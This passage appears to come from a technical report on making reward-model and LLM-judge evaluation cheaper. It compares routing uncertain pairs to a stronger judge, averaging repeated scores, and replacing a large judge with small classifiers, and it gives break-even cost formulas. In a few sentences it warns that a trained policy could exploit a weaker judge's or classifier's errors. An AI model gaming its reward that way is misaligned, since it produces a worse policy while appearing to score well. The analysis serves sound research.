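Here $\phi$ is a set of features computed from the predictor's last hidden state, $\Sigma$ summarises how well the training data cover those features, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The value $u$ is near 1 for a familiar pair and higher for an unfamiliar one. If $u$ passes a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. Because $u$ is separate from the predicted preference, a pair on which people disagree can have a preference probability near 0.5 and still be familiar. A stronger judge would add little for such a pair. Measuring $u$ takes one pass through one model, whereas an ensemble of five reward models would need five passes.

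The table compares this method with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
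| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the available gain. On RM-Bench, where the lower-compute judge was much weaker, sending 44.1% achieved 69%. The times are a poor measure of the speed of DeepSeek-R1's hardware, because its host accepted only 200 requests per minute. That limit accounts for about 900 of the 1,113 seconds on RewardBench.

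The benefit was smaller when the combined judge was used to train a policy. The policy scored 29.8% on Arena-Hard when 18.3% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen pairs did, and 28.1% when none did. A policy could also learn to exploit the weaker judge's errors where $u$ is low, since those pairs never reach the stronger judge.

It would be simpler to look at the gap between the two highest scores and ask for help when it is small. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this in March 2026 and found it hardly better than choosing prompts at random. With help on a quarter of the prompts, the average quality of the chosen response was 0.796, compared with 0.795 for random prompts and 0.834 for the best possible selection of prompts. The expected gain from asking for help at a score gap $m$ is

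$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}\mid m]=P(\text{wrong}\mid m)\times\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid \text{wrong},m]$$

When the gap was larger, the judge was slightly less likely to make an error, but its errors lost more quality. Suppose that a judge with a small gap is wrong 60% of the time and loses 0.10 in quality per error, while a judge with a large gap is wrong 40% of the time and loses 0.15. Help would gain an average of 0.06 in quality in both cases, so the size of the gap is no use in deciding when to get help.

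Part of the problem was the judge's coarse scoring. In a subset of 500 prompts, the top score was tied 99% of the time, so the gap was almost always zero. The finding may not apply to scalar reward models. It also doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, because they didn't use the score gap.

Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval worked better than using the score gap. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% for the score gap. The intervals were too narrow, covering the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative.

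Lail and Markham tried a similar scheme with two sizes of GPT-5.4, sending a response to the larger model when the smaller one's repeated scores varied widely. A low-budget version reached 74.9% on RewardBench 2 at 1.6 times the cost of a single score from the larger model. Averaging eight scores from the smaller model reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost of that single score. The scheme did worse partly because rescoring one of four responses seldom changes which of them wins, and partly because the larger model was only slightly better, reaching 81.5% when averaged over eight scores. DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the predictor it supplemented by much more, at least on RM-Bench.

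### Scoring the same response several times

Repeated scoring worked much better for Lail and Markham, especially when they added a one-sentence criterion to the prompt. Their criterion for mathematics, for example, was to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer correct. Their best result on RewardBench 2 was 85.8%, which they got by adding the criterion and averaging eight scores from Claude Haiku 4.5. This cost 1.3 times as much as a single score from GPT-5.4.

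The reported gain of 13.5 points compares this result with a single score of 72.3% from a different and larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results for GPT-5.4 show how the changes affect one model.

| GPT-5.4 as judge | RewardBench 2 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight scores with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

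Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for reading the prompt once. This ratio implies that writing the short explanation and score makes up about 57% of the cost of a single score. Three scores give about 70% of the gain.

Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. The test counts a tie for first place as an error, and averaging eight scores reduced the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Averaging would do little for a scalar reward model, since its scores rarely tie and a second pass over the same text gives the same result. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2 with one pass per response. Lail and Markham left out one of the benchmark's six parts, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to make the extra computation for repeated scoring look hard to justify for anyone who already has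 a good scalar model. The criterion also depends on knowing what kind of request the user has made.

A judge can use less computation by rescoring responses only when there is no clear winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* simulated a rule that scores four responses once, stops if one clearly wins, and otherwise scores the top two again, up to a limit. This raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0% with an average of 7.7 scores per prompt. Scoring every response five times took 20 scores per prompt and reached 51.4%. The rule thus achieved 87% of the gain with 23% of the extra scores, although a three-point difference on 500 prompts is itself uncertain.

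### Replacing a large judge with small ones

If a judge makes the same few kinds of judgment repeatedly, a developer can train small models to imitate it. Roy Dipta and colleagues did this with the judge that rewarded their claim checker. For each question the checker asked, the original judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, decided whether the document could answer the question, whether the question was focused, whether the checker's answer was correct, and whether leaving that answer out changed the verdict. It also assessed the answers as a set. A claim with three questions therefore needed at least 13 judgments, and GRPO sampled eight attempts at each claim.

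The researchers replaced this judge with eight classifiers of about 400 million parameters each, trained on its earlier verdicts. The classifiers output a label without generating any text.

| | 32-billion-parameter judge | Eight small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifiers, once | None | 24 H100-hours |
| Each training run of the claim checker | 240 H100-hours | 48 H100-hours |
| Accuracy on related benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
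| Accuracy on CoverBench | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 77.0% | 76.4% |

The H100 is a newer and faster GPU than the A100, so these hours aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. For $K$ training runs, the large judge takes $240K$ hours and the small ones take $24+48K$, so the small judges take fewer hours even for a single run (72 against 240). The 24 hours don't include producing the large judge's verdicts that served as labels. If a developer has to do one full run with the large judge to collect them, using the small judges for the second run brings the total to 312 hours, against 480 with the large judge for both.

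The accuracy figures come from benchmarks with known answers, so they are good evidence that the claim checker didn't just learn to fool the classifiers. Part of its reward also came from matching the correct verdict, which didn't require a judge. A policy that writes essays would have no correct verdict to match, and small classifiers might be easier for it to exploit.

### When training a cheap judge pays off

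The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a direct score predictor. Suppose the alternative is an existing reasoning judge that needs no training. Let $T$ be the cost of training the predictor, $L$ the cost of its labels, and $c_R$ and $c_D$ the cost of one verdict from the reasoning judge and the predictor. The predictor pays off after

$$n=\frac{T+L}{c_R-c_D}$$

verdicts. The experiments above suggest values of about 1.4 A100-seconds for $c_R$ and 0.15 for $c_D$, a saving of 1.25 per verdict. Training the predictor took 80 to 160 A100-hours, or 288,000 to 576,000 A100-seconds. If the labels are free, it pays off after about 230,000 to 460,000 verdicts. A policy run with 8,192 verdicts per step reaches that number within 28 to 56 steps. An evaluation of 1,000 responses never comes close, and prompting an existing judge would cost less than half an A100-hour.

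| Situation, with 160 A100-hours of training | Verdicts needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Labels already available | 460,000 |
| 164,000 labels from the reasoning judge itself | 640,000 |
| 20,000 human labels at $1 each, with an A100 at $2 per hour | 29 million |
| Labels already available, reasoning judge ten times as expensive to run | 42,000 |

The prices in the third row are assumed, but they show that human labels can easily make up most of the cost. At those prices, the labels cost as much as 10,000 A100-hours, and the predictor saves money only after about three policy runs as long as those of Liu and colleagues. The estimate of $c_R$ is also rough. If their batch size counted responses instead of prompts, each verdict would have taken eight times as much compute, and the break-even number of verdicts would be far lower. The break-even number of training steps would hardly change,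 because the judge's GPUs used 3.2 A100-hours per step in either case.

A reasoning judge that needs its own training uses more compute in total than a direct score predictor, however many verdicts it gives. Liu and colleagues needed at least five times as much compute to train theirs, and each verdict takes about ten times as much, so the gap widens with use. The extra compute is justified only if it produces a better policy. A judge that uses less compute can end up wasting more if the policy learns to exploit it, because the developer then also loses the 3,840 A100-hours spent training that policy.

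If the policy's responses change so much that the predictor needs new labels and another 160 A100-hours of training after every 40 steps, it will give only about 330,000 verdicts between retrainings. It needs to give 460,000 to make up for the compute spent on training it, so the reasoning judge would use less compute overall, however long the policy trains.
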